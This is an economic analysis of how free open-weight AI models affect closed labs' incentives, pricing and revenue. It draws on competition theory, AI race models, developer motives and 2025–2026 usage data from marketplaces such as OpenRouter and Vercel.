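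If the free model is worth $8, two labs with equally good $10 models can charge only $2, so each earns $1 from its half of the market. A lab that gets ahead still earns $5, because its customers' best alternative is the rival's $10 model. Getting ahead therefore raises its profit by $4, twice as much as when the free model is worth $4. A more valuable free model weakens the incentive for a lab that has fallen behind. That lab earns nothing until it catches up and shares the market for $15 models, when it earns $5.50 if the free model is worth $4 but only $3.50 if it is worth $8.

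The table shows the gain per customer per day in each example.

| Value of free model | One lab, no budget limit | One lab, budget of $8 | Two level labs, one gets ahead | Two labs, laggard catches up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No free model | $5 | $0 | $0 | $7.50 |
| $4 | $5 | $2 | $2 | $5.50 |
| $8 | $5 | $5 | $4 | $3.50 |
| $12 | $3 | $3 | $3 | $1.50 |

In the budget example, and when the labs are level with each other, improving the free model strengthens the incentive to upgrade as long as it stays behind the current closed models. Once it passes them, further improvements to it weaken the incentive in every column.

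Aghion and colleagues find that innovation across whole industries similarly rises and then falls as competition increases, an "inverted U", though for a different reason. Stronger competition makes evenly matched firms hurry to get ahead and makes laggards slower to catch up. Firms therefore spend less time evenly matched, and the discouraging effect on laggards matters more.

In their equations, competition can change who does the research much more than it changes the pace of progress. Suppose a firm that is one step ahead keeps half the industry's revenue as profit, and a laggard can expect to catch up in a little over three years by copying alone. Without competition, level firms would each earn half of what a leader earns. If competition cuts that to nothing, each level firm innovates 59% faster, while laggards do 37% less research. The whole industry advances less than 1% faster, and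 even the best level of competition would raise that to only about 2%.

To test the theory, they compared profit margins with patents at 311 firms listed in London, in 17 industries, between 1973 and 1994. Patenting was highest at about the typical level of competition and lower on either side. The pattern also appeared when they used privatizations, European trade reforms and competition rulings to isolate changes in competition that had little to do with innovation. This is good evidence that competition can either increase or reduce innovation, but weaker evidence about racing, which is mostly a matter of spending. When they used research spending instead of patents, the curve had the same shape but, with a much smaller sample, wasn't statistically significant.

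The leading AI labs look more like level firms than a leader and a laggard. In Amazon's software test, the best closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic were only four percentage points apart. But if the labs already compete hard on price, a free model that is worse than all of theirs has little further effect. In the example, two labs in a price war earn almost nothing from their current models, and getting ahead is worth $5 whether the free model is worth $4 or $8. The escape-competition effect therefore occurs only if the free model lowers prices that the closed labs had kept high.

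### Costs, funding and optimism

jessicata lists several things the calculation leaves out, beginning with the possibility that open models make closed ones easier to train. Suppose a new company would have to spend $1,200 per customer to build the $15 model from scratch. With a free model worth $4, it would earn $1,100, so it stays out. A free model worth $12 would reduce its revenue to $300. But if the company could build on the free weights for $250, it would now enter the market. Free weights can thus bring more firms close to the frontier even though each of them earns less.

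A free model may also increase demand for a better one. A business that starts with the free model may later want to upgrade, and it can switch fairly easily because its software is already built around AI. The $500 upgrade gain is per customer, so 20% more customers would make the total gain 20% larger.

A lab also has to pay for its upgrade. With a free model worth $8, the current model brings in only $200 per customer over the 100 days. An upgrade that costs $450 would still be worthwhile, but the lab would need at least $250 from elsewhere. Investors may hesitate, since the upgraded model would earn $700, down from $1,100 without the free model. A lab with a rich parent company can ignore this problem for longer than one that relies on outside money.

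People who start AI companies tend to be very confident that they will succeed, which can delay the effect of lower profits. In the earlier example, a founder who was certain that the free model would reach $12 on day 50 would expect a gain of $400 and drop the $450 upgrade. One who put the chance at only 10% would expect a gain of $490 and go ahead. If that founder is wrong, the lab will find out only after it has trained the model.

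Some labs may also care about things other than profit. Suppose a lab would rather not train an upgrade because it thinks advancing the frontier is dangerous. The upgrade costs $400 per customer, and the lab needs $250 per customer after any training costs to stay in business. With a free model worth $4, it earns $600 without upgrading and can afford to wait. With a free model worth $8, it would earn only $200 without upgrading, so it has to upgrade, which leaves it with $300. A release can therefore force a reluctant lab to race in order to survive. A free model worth $12 would put the lab out of business whether or not it upgraded. If the lab's reluctance simply grew in proportion to its lead over the free model, it would reduce the gain from upgrading by the same amount whatever the free model was worth.

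Saint-Paul's *Growth Effects of non Proprietary Innovation* models an economy in which philanthropists give away their inventions while companies sell theirs. In the model, the free inventions can crowd out so many commercial ones that total innovation falls in the long run.

Bostrom (2017), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, treats Saint-Paul's result as a possible exception. He says a rule forcing all developers to be more open could reduce research by making it less profitable, though firms would still have reasons to do some, such as keeping up their skills or attracting good researchers. But he expects a single lab's decision to share more than is profitable to speed up progress on balance, at least when the lab shares theory or methods rather than a product that competes directly with commercial ones. Open-weight models usually do compete directly with commercial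 products, so there is less reason to expect faster progress from releasing weights than from publishing research papers.

### When winning matters more than revenue

A lab may be racing for a prize much larger than its current profits. Suppose it believes that the first AI system able to improve itself without human help would be worth $5 trillion to its owner, and that training its next model would raise its chance of building that system first by one percentage point. That extra chance is worth $50 billion. A free model that cut the upgrade gain from $5 billion to $1 billion would make little difference to a decision about a $20 billion training run.

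A free model would matter more if it changed how much a country gains by winning the race instead of losing it. That difference drives the race, and anything that spreads the winner's technology makes it smaller. Suppose that winning is worth 100 to a country and losing is worth 20. If the loser could soon steal the winner's model weights, winning might be worth only 70 and losing 50. The difference would fall from 80 to 20, so both countries would have less reason to race. Better security would restore the original difference and could therefore intensify the race, though the risk of misuse by a thief is still a reason to protect the weights.

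In theory, open releases should discourage racing if the winner's model will also become public. A laggard's release of a weaker model doesn't have this effect, because the winner keeps nearly all of its lead, although competitors may copy some of the winner's abilities through distillation.

Bostrom also argues that developers have less reason to put speed before safety when they expect to share in the benefits even if they lose the race. But Bostrom points out that openness isn't a credible commitment to share if the developer can end it later. Meta, for example, has changed course and now keeps its strongest model closed while releasing a weaker one.

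Bostrom's main concern is that openness would bring competitors closer together. Suppose an AI system needs six months of safety work after it is otherwise finished. A lab with a large lead could do that work and still finish first, but one with close competitors might have to choose between safety and winning. The same problem arises if a safety measure makes the system slower or less capable.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, put this concern into a model. Each team has some level of capability and chooses how much safety to provide, from 0 to 1. Safety slows the team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety builds the AI first. It then causes a disaster with a probability of 1 minus its safety level. Each team also has a level of enmity toward the others, from 0 if it doesn't mind losing to 1 if a rival's success would be as bad as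 a disaster. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the leading team chooses

safety = lead / enmity,

up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.5 and an enmity of 1, the chance of disaster is 50%. If openness cuts the lead in half, the chance rises to 75%. But if the teams also become half as hostile because they expect to share the benefits, it falls back to 50%. Bostrom's two arguments about openness can therefore cancel out.

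Openness could also increase the number of teams. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, suppose capability varies between 0 and 2 and enmity is 1. If everyone knows every team's capability, the average chance of disaster is 42% with two teams and 67% with five. If no team knows even its own capability, the chance is 0% with two teams and 60% with five. They are surprised that information makes the race more dangerous, and releasing a strong model gives rivals some information about its developer's capability.

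That result depends on the best team being certain to win. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck. When teams learn one another's capabilities, those that find they are close cut back on safety, and those that find they are far apart compete less. The second effect is larger unless a small lead almost guarantees victory, so public information is usually safer than each team knowing only its own capability.

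These theoretical models are about cutting corners on safety and don't include research spending. They apply to racing to release AI models sooner, since a lab can save time by testing less, but they don't show that a lab would train larger ones.

These arguments also apply less directly to open weights than to the sharing of code and research, which was mainly what Bostrom meant by openness. Astral Codex Ten recalls objecting to OpenAI's original plan to be open when the importance of computing power wasn't yet clear, on the assumption that AI would take the form of algorithms that could leak and let anyone become a frontier lab. Someone who downloads weights today still lacks the hardware to train a frontier model, so a release probably narrows the race less than Bostrom feared. The blog estimates that free models are about six months behind, which would give a leading lab just enough time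 for Bostrom's six months of safety work before they caught up, though its closed competitors would probably catch up sooner.

### Governments

A government may want its country to have the best AI whether or not anyone makes money from it. If such a government has decided that its country is too far behind to compete, a free model that lets its researchers get close to the frontier could lead it to try, and the low price of AI would not deter it.

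Even the news of a strong model could have this effect. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* suggests that DeepSeek's success showed the world, and probably many Chinese officials, that China was not as far behind as they had thought. But an equally good closed model would have sent much the same signal, as long as outsiders could test it.

On July 17, 2026, the day after Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai to "encourage open-source", according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026). The speech supports the view that governments judge open models by more than their revenue, but it doesn't show that open releases made China spend more.

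The leading country's government could respond as well. Francis (2026), the chief executive of an AI company that serves law enforcement, argues that free Chinese models could destroy American labs' incentive to invest. Francis expects the US government would then step in because it sees a lead in AI as a military advantage. It could guarantee or directly finance training runs and keep the most capable models for itself and its partners. It might also discourage large companies from using foreign open-weight models, which would restore some of closed labs' revenue.

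In the earlier example, the free model that reached $12 cut the upgrade gain to $400, $50 less than the upgrade cost. A subsidy of a little over $50 per customer would reverse the lab's decision. A government that cared mainly about staying ahead could therefore undo the free model's effect fairly cheaply, at least while the upgrade was close to profitable. Francis accepts that a subsidy may never be necessary, since many customers may keep paying for American models.

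Governments could also use technology sharing to slow a race. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a bargain in which a leader shares some of its discoveries and a laggard agrees not to pursue the most dangerous technology. The paper compares this bargain to the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, under which countries that give up nuclear weapons get help with civilian nuclear power.

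Sharing technology can persuade a laggard to stop racing when payments would not. A laggard that takes a single payment can keep the money and go on racing. Regular payments also fail, because the leader will stop paying once the laggard is too far behind to catch up, and the laggard knows this from the start. Shared technology keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race if the leader breaks its promise. When the rewards for winning are high, the bargain works only if the gap between them is neither too large nor too small.

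This bargain doesn't work with an open-weight release, because everyone gets the model whether or not they stop racing, and the developer can't take it back from a country that breaks an agreement. A leader that had already released its best model would also have less to offer in return for restraint.

### What each assumption implies

The clearest result of the revenue calculation is that once free models have passed a lab's current model, any further improvement in them weakens the lab's incentive to upgrade in every version of the example. Many of the other assumptions can hold at the same time, and some strengthen the incentive while others weaken it.

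| Assumption | Effect of a better free model on the incentive to build |
|---|---|
| One closed lab, buyers pay the full difference in value, and free models stay behind its current model | None |
| One closed lab, buyers pay the full difference in value, and free models will pass its current model | Weaker |
| Buyers have a fixed budget, and the current model already uses it up | Stronger, until free models pass the current model |
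| Level closed labs have avoided a price war | Stronger for those labs, until free models pass their current models |
| Level closed labs are already in a price war | None, until free models pass their current models |
| A closed lab is behind its closed rivals | Weaker for that lab |
| A new company has to build a model from scratch | Weaker for that company |
| A new company can build on the free weights | Stronger if its costs fall by more than its revenue |
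| Free models bring in new customers for closed ones | Stronger |
| A lab relies on current revenue to pay for training | Weaker |
| Founders are overconfident | Little change at first |
| A lab is reluctant to advance the frontier but has to stay in business | Stronger, unless no upgrade could save it |
| The winner takes a huge prize that free models don't affect | Little change |
| The winner's model will also become public | Weaker |
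| A trailing government decides that it can catch up | Stronger |
| A leading government pays for training that is no longer profitable | Little change, because public money replaces private money |

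## When does releasing weights against a leader pay, and do developers do it for that reason?

A developer that gives away a model it could have sold needs something in return. Part of that return could be a weaker leader, outside help, recruits, or more demand for the developer's other products. Existing models of open AI releases rely on the last three benefits and leave out any wish to harm the leader.

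### A race in which releases only help

Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel (2026), in *Why Open Source?*, model a race in which a developer's payoff is its own scientific progress minus that of its best rival. A developer that releases its model makes more progress because outsiders fix bugs, build extensions and improve its reputation, which helps it recruit. Its rivals also make more progress, since they can study the model and build on it. A developer therefore releases its model if

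its gain from the community > its best rival's gain from the release.

Suppose the laggard is at 5 and the leader at 9, and a release would move them to 6 and 9.5. The gap would narrow from 4 to 3.5, so the release would benefit the laggard even though it also moves the leader forward.

The leader has less reason to do the same. Suppose the community would also add 1 to the leader's position, but the laggard would gain 2 by learning from the stronger model. The lead would shrink from 4 to 3, so the leader keeps its model closed. Mladenovic and colleagues conclude that when every model is closed, the weaker developers are the most likely to open theirs, because the leaders can learn little from them.

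A third developer can change whether a release helps the laggard. Suppose another lab is at 8 and would gain 2.5 from the release. It would overtake the leader at 10.5, leaving the laggard 4.5 behind its best rival, compared with 4 without a release. A partial release could still help. Mladenovic and colleagues allow for partial releases and give open weights as an example. If all the effects are proportional to how much the laggard releases, its best choice is to release half. Its two rivals are then level at 9.25, and the laggard, at 5.5, is 3.75 behind.

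However, a smaller gap may not be worth much. Mladenovic and colleagues describe the race as winner-takes-all, but they count narrowing the gap as a gain for a developer even if that developer still loses.

### Adding the leader's lost profit

Mladenovic and colleagues assume that a release can only help rivals, so their model doesn't cover a developer that releases weights to damage the leader. It is easy to extend. A release can cut the leader's profit, and a leader with less money may make less progress. The release also costs the developer sales, and therefore money it could have spent on research. Let *g* be the developer's gain from the community and *s* the progress it loses along with those sales. Let *k* be the leader's gain from studying the model and *h* the progress the leader loses along with its profit. The release now pays if

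*g* + *h* > *k* + *s*.

The table continues the example with two developers. It assumes that lost sales set the laggard back by 0.8 and that lost profit either sets the leader back by 0.6 or spurs it to gain an extra 0.3.

| | Laggard | Leader | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No release | 5 | 9 | 4 |
| Release, with no effect on sales or profit | 6 | 9.5 | 3.5 |
| The laggard also loses sales | 5.2 | 9.5 | 4.3 |
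| The leader also loses profit and slows down | 5.2 | 8.9 | 3.7 |
| The leader loses profit and speeds up instead | 5.2 | 9.8 | 4.6 |

Given the sales it loses, the laggard benefits from the release only if the leader slows down. If the leader instead responds to lower profits by trying harder to get ahead, as in the escape-competition effect, the laggard ends up further behind than if it had done nothing. A developer that releases weights to slow the leader is therefore relying on a response that economic theory doesn't guarantee.

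The release also has to harm every lab near the front. Suppose it sets the leader back from 9 to 8, but a second closed lab stays at 8.8 because a rich parent company pays for its research. The laggard's strongest rival is then at 8.8 instead of 9, a drop of only 0.2. Google can pay for training out of its advertising business, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic depend on their customers and investors.

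### Why weaker developers release more anyway

Two other models connect openness with a developer's competitive position, but neither includes a developer that wants to hurt a leader. In the model by Xu and colleagues, an established developer knows that a competitor will arrive later. Publishing more about its AI model makes it cheaper for a customer to adapt, so the customer uses it more, but the customer can also reuse some of the published material to adapt the competitor's model. Suppose both developers will charge the same fee, and experience with the first model has cut the customer's cost of adapting its successor by a third. The customer stays if the published material cuts the cost of adapting the competitor's model by a fifth, but leaves if it cuts that cost by half.

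A developer that wants to keep the customer therefore holds something back, while one that expects to lose the customer anyway publishes everything and charges a high fee while it can. This gives a developer with a weak hold on its customers a reason to be open that doesn't involve harming anyone. In Xu and colleagues' analysis, disclosure helps the competitor, whereas a defensive release is meant to hurt it. They also hold the basic capability of the AI models fixed, so a release can't slow anyone's research.

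Qiu, Laufer and colleagues study a developer that decides how open to make a general-purpose model, which a specialist company then improves (*A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*, 2025). The developer gets a share of the revenue if the model is closed, but only a better reputation if it is fully open. Qiu and colleagues find that developers tend to keep strong models closed, because those models sell well without the specialist's help.

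Qiu and colleagues' equations show why that help matters less to a strong model. If running costs are a tenth of revenue, the specialist adds 0.45 to a fully open model's performance, however good the model already is. That makes a model that starts at 0.1 more than five times as good, but improves one that starts at 5 by only 9%. They leave competition with a closed incumbent to future work.

In all these models, weaker developers have more reason to release their weights, even though no developer is trying to damage a rival. So the fact that weaker developers release more than leaders is poor evidence of a defensive motive.

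An estimate based on actual releases leaves more room for a strategic motive. In *Competing for the Future of AI*, Jamison and Yu (2026) used data from Hugging Face, a site where developers publish models, to estimate what developers gain from openness. Their preliminary finding is that the immediate benefits cover less than half of the immediate costs. They attribute the rest to later gains. These come when outside developers adapt the model and its owner learns from their work, which makes the next model better and attracts more users.

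But Jamison and Yu infer the size of these later gains from the developers' choices, assuming those choices were worthwhile. If openness costs a developer $10 million and brings in $4 million immediately, the developer must expect at least $6 million from something else. Either a better next model or a weaker rival could explain the $6 million.

### Who would pay to weaken the leader?

A weaker leader helps every firm that is trying to catch up, but only the firm that releases its weights gives up sales. Economists call this a free-rider problem. Suppose there are five laggards, and each would gain $300 million if one of them released a model that weakened the leader. The release would cost the firm that made it $500 million in sales. Together the laggards would gain $1.5 billion, three times the cost, but none of them would make the release alone because it would lose more than it gained.

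Even if releasing a model were cheaper, it's possible that no laggard would do it. If the cost were $100 million, each laggard would release its model if nobody else did, but would rather let another firm pay. Suppose they can't coordinate, and each releases its model with the probability that leaves the others indifferent between releasing and waiting. With two laggards, there is an 11% chance that nobody releases a model. With five, the chance is 25%, because each firm relies more on the others.

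The example also assumes that every laggard gains, but a laggard that sells a closed model has to compete with the free one, and may lose more from that than it gains from the harm to the leader. The releasing firm also has to keep paying for new releases, because the effect of each one fades.

The cost of releasing weights matters least to firms that have few sales to lose or can earn the money back elsewhere. Moonshot was short of computing capacity, so it couldn't have served many more customers. Meta makes most of its money from advertising. Alibaba and Amazon rent out computers on which customers can run free models, and Nvidia sells the chips. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Economic Warfare & Chinese AI* puts the gross margin on AI chips at 75%. At that margin, a free model that cost Nvidia $300 million would pay for itself if it led to $400 million in extra chip sales, regardless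 of its effect on the leading labs.

Nvidia and Amazon benefit from cheap models even if nobody is racing, as Merck did from its public gene database. But they don't necessarily want the leading labs to suffer. The labs' demand for computing power supports Nvidia's sales, so Nvidia could lose business if free models forced the labs to cut back. Amazon earns money by reselling Anthropic's Claude.

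### OpenAI's and Meta's changes of policy

OpenAI's founders promised openness when Google was well ahead of them. Their December 2015 announcement encouraged researchers to publish and said that OpenAI would share any patents with the world. A month later, co-founder Ilya Sutskever wrote in an email, which OpenAI published in 2024, that sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being because it helped with recruitment. The email is better evidence of OpenAI's motives than the announcement, since Sutskever wasn't writing for the public. Google also had no chatbot revenue to undercut at the time. By 2023, Sutskever was calling the decision to open-source OpenAI's technology "wrong" (Fortune, 2023).

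OpenAI returned to open weights in August 2025 with its gpt-oss models. *Flooding the AI Frontier*, a blog post by bturtel, who has an AI start-up, reports that OpenAI admitted Chinese open-weight models had motivated the release. OpenAI was reacting to rivals that were giving their models away, and by then it was one of the leaders whose prices free models could threaten.

Meta has changed its policy more often. According to Jamison and Yu, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in 2023 that the main reason for releasing the Llama models was to gain market share and build an ecosystem around Meta. In a July 2024 letter, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, he added that Meta didn't want to depend on a competitor's closed platform, as it had on Apple's. He also wrote that releasing a model doesn't undercut Meta's revenue because Meta, unlike the closed labs, doesn't rely on selling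 access to models.

That last argument describes the kind of firm that could afford to attack the leaders' profits. But Zuckerberg used it to explain why Meta could afford to release its weights, and he gave other reasons for wanting to. A company that fears depending on a supplier has an ordinary reason to make sure a free alternative exists, as IBM did when it supported Linux.

Meta then became more cautious. Its *Personal Superintelligence* (2025) said that new safety concerns meant the company would have to be careful about what it released. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) reports that Meta kept the first Muse model closed in April 2026 but promised open ones later. Patience's *Meta Reopens Its Models* (2026) describes Meta's return to openness in August, when it released a small model called Muse Glimmer and promised to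 publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, five days after launching that model as closed.

Zuckerberg explained the decision in Meta's essay *The Future is for Everyone*. He argues that AI will be safe only if no small group controls it, and that most other labs build AI for companies and governments. He warns that if those labs lead, the balance of power will favor large institutions over individuals. This is the clearest statement of a motive against the leaders from any of these developers, though it concerns their power rather than their profits. Zuckerberg also had foreign rivals in mind, and Fortune (2026) reports that he called for American open models to be the best in the world and opposed restrictions on foreign ones.

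Meta's releases in October 2026 fit the essay only partly. The company introduced Muse Wonder, its strongest model, and kept the weights private. It sells access through its API and offers a fuller version only to subscribers of Muse Code, its coding tool (Kanchwala, 2026, *Meta Launches Muse Wonder & Muse Wonder Full Advanced AI Models*). Kitson reports that Meta's Alexandr Wang cited security and performance as the reasons for keeping the model closed. Three days after introducing Muse Wonder, Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open.

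Meta probably did not mainly want to damage the leading labs, since releasing Muse Wonder's weights would have hurt them more. It also seems unlikely that Meta's main aim was to sell Muse Wonder, since it gave away a capable alternative in the same week. Patience (2026) observes in *Patience on AI* that Meta makes no money directly from either model. It has no cloud business or enterprise sales force to sell Muse Wonder, and the free model will be good enough for many of the customers it needs.

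Patience said in August that Meta uses open weights to get its models onto hardware it doesn't control. That fits Muse Spark Open, which Meta optimized for Apple's desktop computers. Recruitment, distribution and fear of depending on other companies could explain Meta's open releases even if no closed lab were making a profit, though pressure on competitors' prices may have been a welcome side effect.

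### Who signed the open-weights letter?

Microsoft and other companies argued in a July 2026 open letter that open weights increase competition, lower costs and protect customers from being locked in to one supplier. They also asked the government for shared data and evaluation tools, and for computing power for start-ups and researchers. They defended distillation as a legitimate technique, a position that suits developers trying to catch up.

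Only a few of the 25 original signatories train large models of their own, including Meta, Mistral and Reflection. Nvidia and Dell sell hardware, and Microsoft sells cloud computing. Box, Replit and ServiceNow build products on top of AI models, and the investors Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator own stakes in start-ups that do the same. For most of these companies, a cheaper model either cuts their costs or increases demand for what they sell. They would have good reason to support open weights even if they didn't care who led the race.

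The version of the letter on Microsoft's website has more than 200 signatories, including OpenAI and Google. Leading closed labs are unlikely to sign a letter they regard as an attack on their business, though signing doesn't commit them to releasing anything. Google also earns money by hosting other developers' models. Anthropic isn't on the list, and its chief executive responded to the debate with a warning about misuse. The company earns nearly all its money from closed models and has no chip or cloud business that would benefit from free ones.

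The letter is good evidence of who expects to gain from open weights, but weaker evidence of why developers release them, because most of the companies that signed it have no frontier model to release.

### Do Chinese developers aim to undercut American labs?

Peter Burns, who runs the Irregular Warfare Initiative, makes the strongest version of the claim. In Burns' account, Chinese developers copy American models through distillation and give the results away so that American labs can't earn back what they spend. Investment in the labs then dries up, they slow down, and China overtakes them. Burns accepts that profit margins may fall in any maturing industry, but argues that American labs would have recovered their investment by 2032, whereas a collapse in margins now would come while they are still investing.

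This account of what free models could do is plausible, but it is weak evidence of intent. Burns cites government subsidies, including help that cuts AI companies' energy costs by up to half, but cites no document in which a Chinese official or company describes weakening American labs as the goal. The article also treats China as a single actor, although Chinese developers compete with one another.

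bturtel makes a more cautious case. The post compares free models to China's subsidized solar panels and electric vehicles, which helped Chinese manufacturers dominate those industries. It also suggests that the government may simply want Chinese companies to adopt AI, or may be responding to American restrictions on chip exports. And it doubts that free models could do as much damage as cheap manufacturing did, because several American AI companies have large incomes from other businesses.

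bturtel observes that when an American company hosts a Chinese open-weight model, the developer usually earns nothing. This seems to favor the hostile explanation, but the developer may have lost few sales, because many of those users wouldn't have sent their data to a server in China. It also gains a reputation abroad and other people's improvements to its model.

The licenses are a better test of motive. A developer that only wanted to push American prices down would let anyone host its model for free. Z.ai did this by releasing GLM-5.2 under the MIT license, which lets anyone use, change or sell the work. That fits an attempt to lower American prices, but it also fits an attempt to win as many users as possible. Moonshot restricts large companies that host Kimi K3, which suggests that it wants to be paid.

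Free-riding is another reason to doubt that individual Chinese companies are trying to weaken American labs. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai would share the benefits, but each would bear the cost of its own releases and lose customers to the other companies' releases. A government could solve this problem by paying for the releases, since it would consider the gains to all the country's companies. China's subsidies and Xi Jinping's call to encourage open source are consistent with such a plan, but they are equally consistent with the government wanting cheap AI for the country's factories, hospitals and offices.

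The motive for releasing weights doesn't change what American labs can charge today, but it affects how long the releases are likely to continue. A company that releases weights to attract users or recruits may stop when it has a model worth selling, as Meta did with Muse Wonder. A government that wanted to weaken American labs would have the most reason to continue then, because a free model hurts them most when it is close to the frontier.

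## Have open releases cut what the leading labs earn?

Open-weight models have taken over much of the low-priced end of the AI market, yet the leading closed labs earn several times what they earned a year ago. This could happen if open models mostly replace closed ones for work that no longer brings in much money. It is harder to tell how much more the labs would have earned without open models.

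### Prices and usage in 2025

The most detailed price comparisons use data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can buy access to hundreds of models through one interface. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) matched the prices of 152 models with their scores on an index of eight benchmarks. Open models cost about 87% less per input token than closed models with the same score, after allowing for the models' age, features and developers.

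Most customers still chose closed models. Open models' share of OpenRouter's tokens rose from about 25% in January 2025 to 45% in August, then fell back to 25% by December. Demirer and colleagues attribute the decline to popular new closed models from xAI, such as Grok Code Fast 1.

In *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, Nagle and Yue (2025) found that closed models processed about 80% of OpenRouter's tokens at six times the price of open ones, leaving open models with less than 5% of the revenue. Closed models scored only about 10% higher on the main benchmarks, and the best open models usually caught up within three to six months.

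Nagle and Yue then looked for customers who used a closed model when an open one was cheaper and scored better on the benchmarks. If all of them had switched, the average price of a token would have fallen by more than 70%. They estimate that customers across the whole market would have saved about $24.8 billion in 2025.

That figure is also a rough estimate of the revenue that closed labs kept despite having a cheaper competitor. OpenRouter handles just under 1% of the market, and other ways of scaling up its data give estimates from $20 billion to $48 billion. Nagle and Yue also can't tell why customers stayed. The labs' revenue is fairly safe if closed models are better in ways that benchmarks miss, but they could lose much of it later if customers stayed out of habit or because switching was a nuisance.

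Closed labs responded to free models by releasing better models at about the old price, rather than by cutting the prices of models already on sale. Anthropic did this when it replaced Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Claude 4 Sonnet. Demirer and colleagues found that, weighted by use, closed models changed price in 0.9% of weeks, compared with 10.5% for open ones. Customers who wanted the best model kept paying roughly the same, while those happy with last year's quality could pay far less. The lowest price for a model as good as GPT-4 fell about a thousandfold in two years. Free models surely contributed, but so did cheaper computing and competition among the closed labs.

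### Kimi K3 and the summer of 2026

Open-weight models' share of use grew much faster in 2026. The cloud company Vercel runs a gateway that passes requests from its customers' applications to AI models, and publishes monthly usage figures. Its *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026) reports that open-weight models processed 11% of the gateway's tokens in April and 29% in June, but accounted for less than 4% of spending.

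Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16. Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) covers July. The August shares are from Vaughan-Nichols's *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (2026), and the August change in price is from Kitson's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (2026). The last row of the table is calculated from the two shares.

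| | June | July | August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight share of tokens | 29% | 36% | 56% |
| Open-weight share of spending | Under 4% | 8.6% | 14% |
| Change in average price per token since the month before | About zero | −13.6% | −23.2% |
| Average price of other models' tokens, compared with open-weight ones | More than 9 times | 6 times | 8 times |

In October, heise online's *Vercel-Index* (2026) reported that the open-weight share of tokens had passed 70%.

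Kimi K3's revenue mattered more than its token volume. Until July, cheap open-weight models had gained users but very little revenue. Then Moonshot's share of spending on the gateway quadrupled to 2.3%, and Moonshot and Z.ai together accounted for more than 90% of the growth in open-weight spending. Vercel calls K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 the first open-weight models to do a meaningful share of the work that closed models used to do.

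Neither was especially cheap, as customers paid more than 11 times as much per token for them as for DeepSeek's models. Moonshot's list price for K3 was well above what OpenAI charged for GPT-5 in November 2025, which Nagle and Yue put at $1.25 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. Customers who bought K3 from Moonshot at that price were treating it much like another closed model. So K3's early success is better evidence that a new competitor had arrived than that an open-weight model had made capable AI almost free.

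Closed labs still took in more money on the gateway in July, the month K3 came out, than in June. If customers spent $100 in June, at least $96 went to models other than the open-weight ones. Total spending rose 37%, so they spent $137 in July, of which about $125 went to those other models, an increase of at least 25%. It is less clear whether spending on those models rose again in August. Prices fell 23.2% and the open-weight share of spending rose to 14%, so it rose only if customers used at least 38% more tokens than in July. Usage had grown 59% the month before.

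Vercel describes the demand for K3 as new, because customers barely reduced their use of Moonshot's older models. But some of those customers might otherwise have bought more from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, and the gateway's figures can't show how many.

The average price customers paid fell in July because they changed models. If they had kept June's mix, it would have been about the same as in June. Of the teams that used the gateway heavily in both months, three in five moved at least a quarter of their tokens to a different model. Not all of them moved to cheaper models. A quarter of the teams cut their cost per token by more than 30%, while another quarter paid at least 20% more. Most of the teams that paid more had been paying less than average.

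One explanation is that companies need different models at different stages of a project. The State of AI describes companies that use an expensive frontier model to test whether an idea works, then switch to a cheap open-weight model once the work becomes routine. The closed lab earns money from the test but loses the larger volume of work that follows.

Vercel's customers may have been unusually quick to switch, since changing models on its gateway takes one line of code. Databricks, which sells data and AI software to large companies, measured a much smaller open-weight share in July, 7.3%, but it had reached 30.9% by November, as Blake (2026) reports in *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises*. Lambert (2026), in *How big is the open model economy today?*, warns that every measure of open-model use is very imprecise, but the open-weight share rose on both platforms. The true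 share may be higher, because these platforms can't count the tokens that companies process on their own computers.

### Free models or closed rivals?

A closed lab can lose business to open-weight models or to other closed labs. Google's share of the gateway's tokens fell from 24% to 11% in July, and most of the lost share went to DeepSeek's open-weight model, particularly in personal assistants. DeepSeek's tokens are so cheap that a customer who makes that switch keeps most of what it used to pay Google.

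Anthropic's slowdown in the third quarter seems to have had more to do with OpenAI than with open models. Its revenue grew 45% from the second quarter, after growing 147% the quarter before, and the increase in dollars also fell, from $6.9 billion to $5.2 billion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, blames Anthropic's own models, several of which users disliked, and the strength of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Mowshowitz also mentions concerns about how Anthropic's Fable model retains customers' data, and a possible seasonal dip. The timing also fits a loss of business to free models, since K3 came out two weeks into the quarter.

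Vercel's July figures support that explanation. Anthropic's share of tokens fell only two percentage points, to 30%, and it collected 65% of all spending. Its average price rose from 3.4 times that of other labs in June to 4.4 times in July. If K3 had been holding down Anthropic's prices, that gap should have narrowed. The comparison is imperfect because part of the increase came from the return of Claude Fable 5, an expensive model that US export controls had kept off the market for three weeks.

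OpenAI's average price fell in July to 58% of its June level, mainly because its customers bought a cheaper mix of models. GPT-5-Nano, the cheapest model in the GPT-5 family, accounted for 85% of the tokens OpenAI added that month. Peterson (2026) notes in *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?* that OpenAI processed nearly twice as many tokens on the gateway in July as in June, but its revenue at list prices rose only about 15%.

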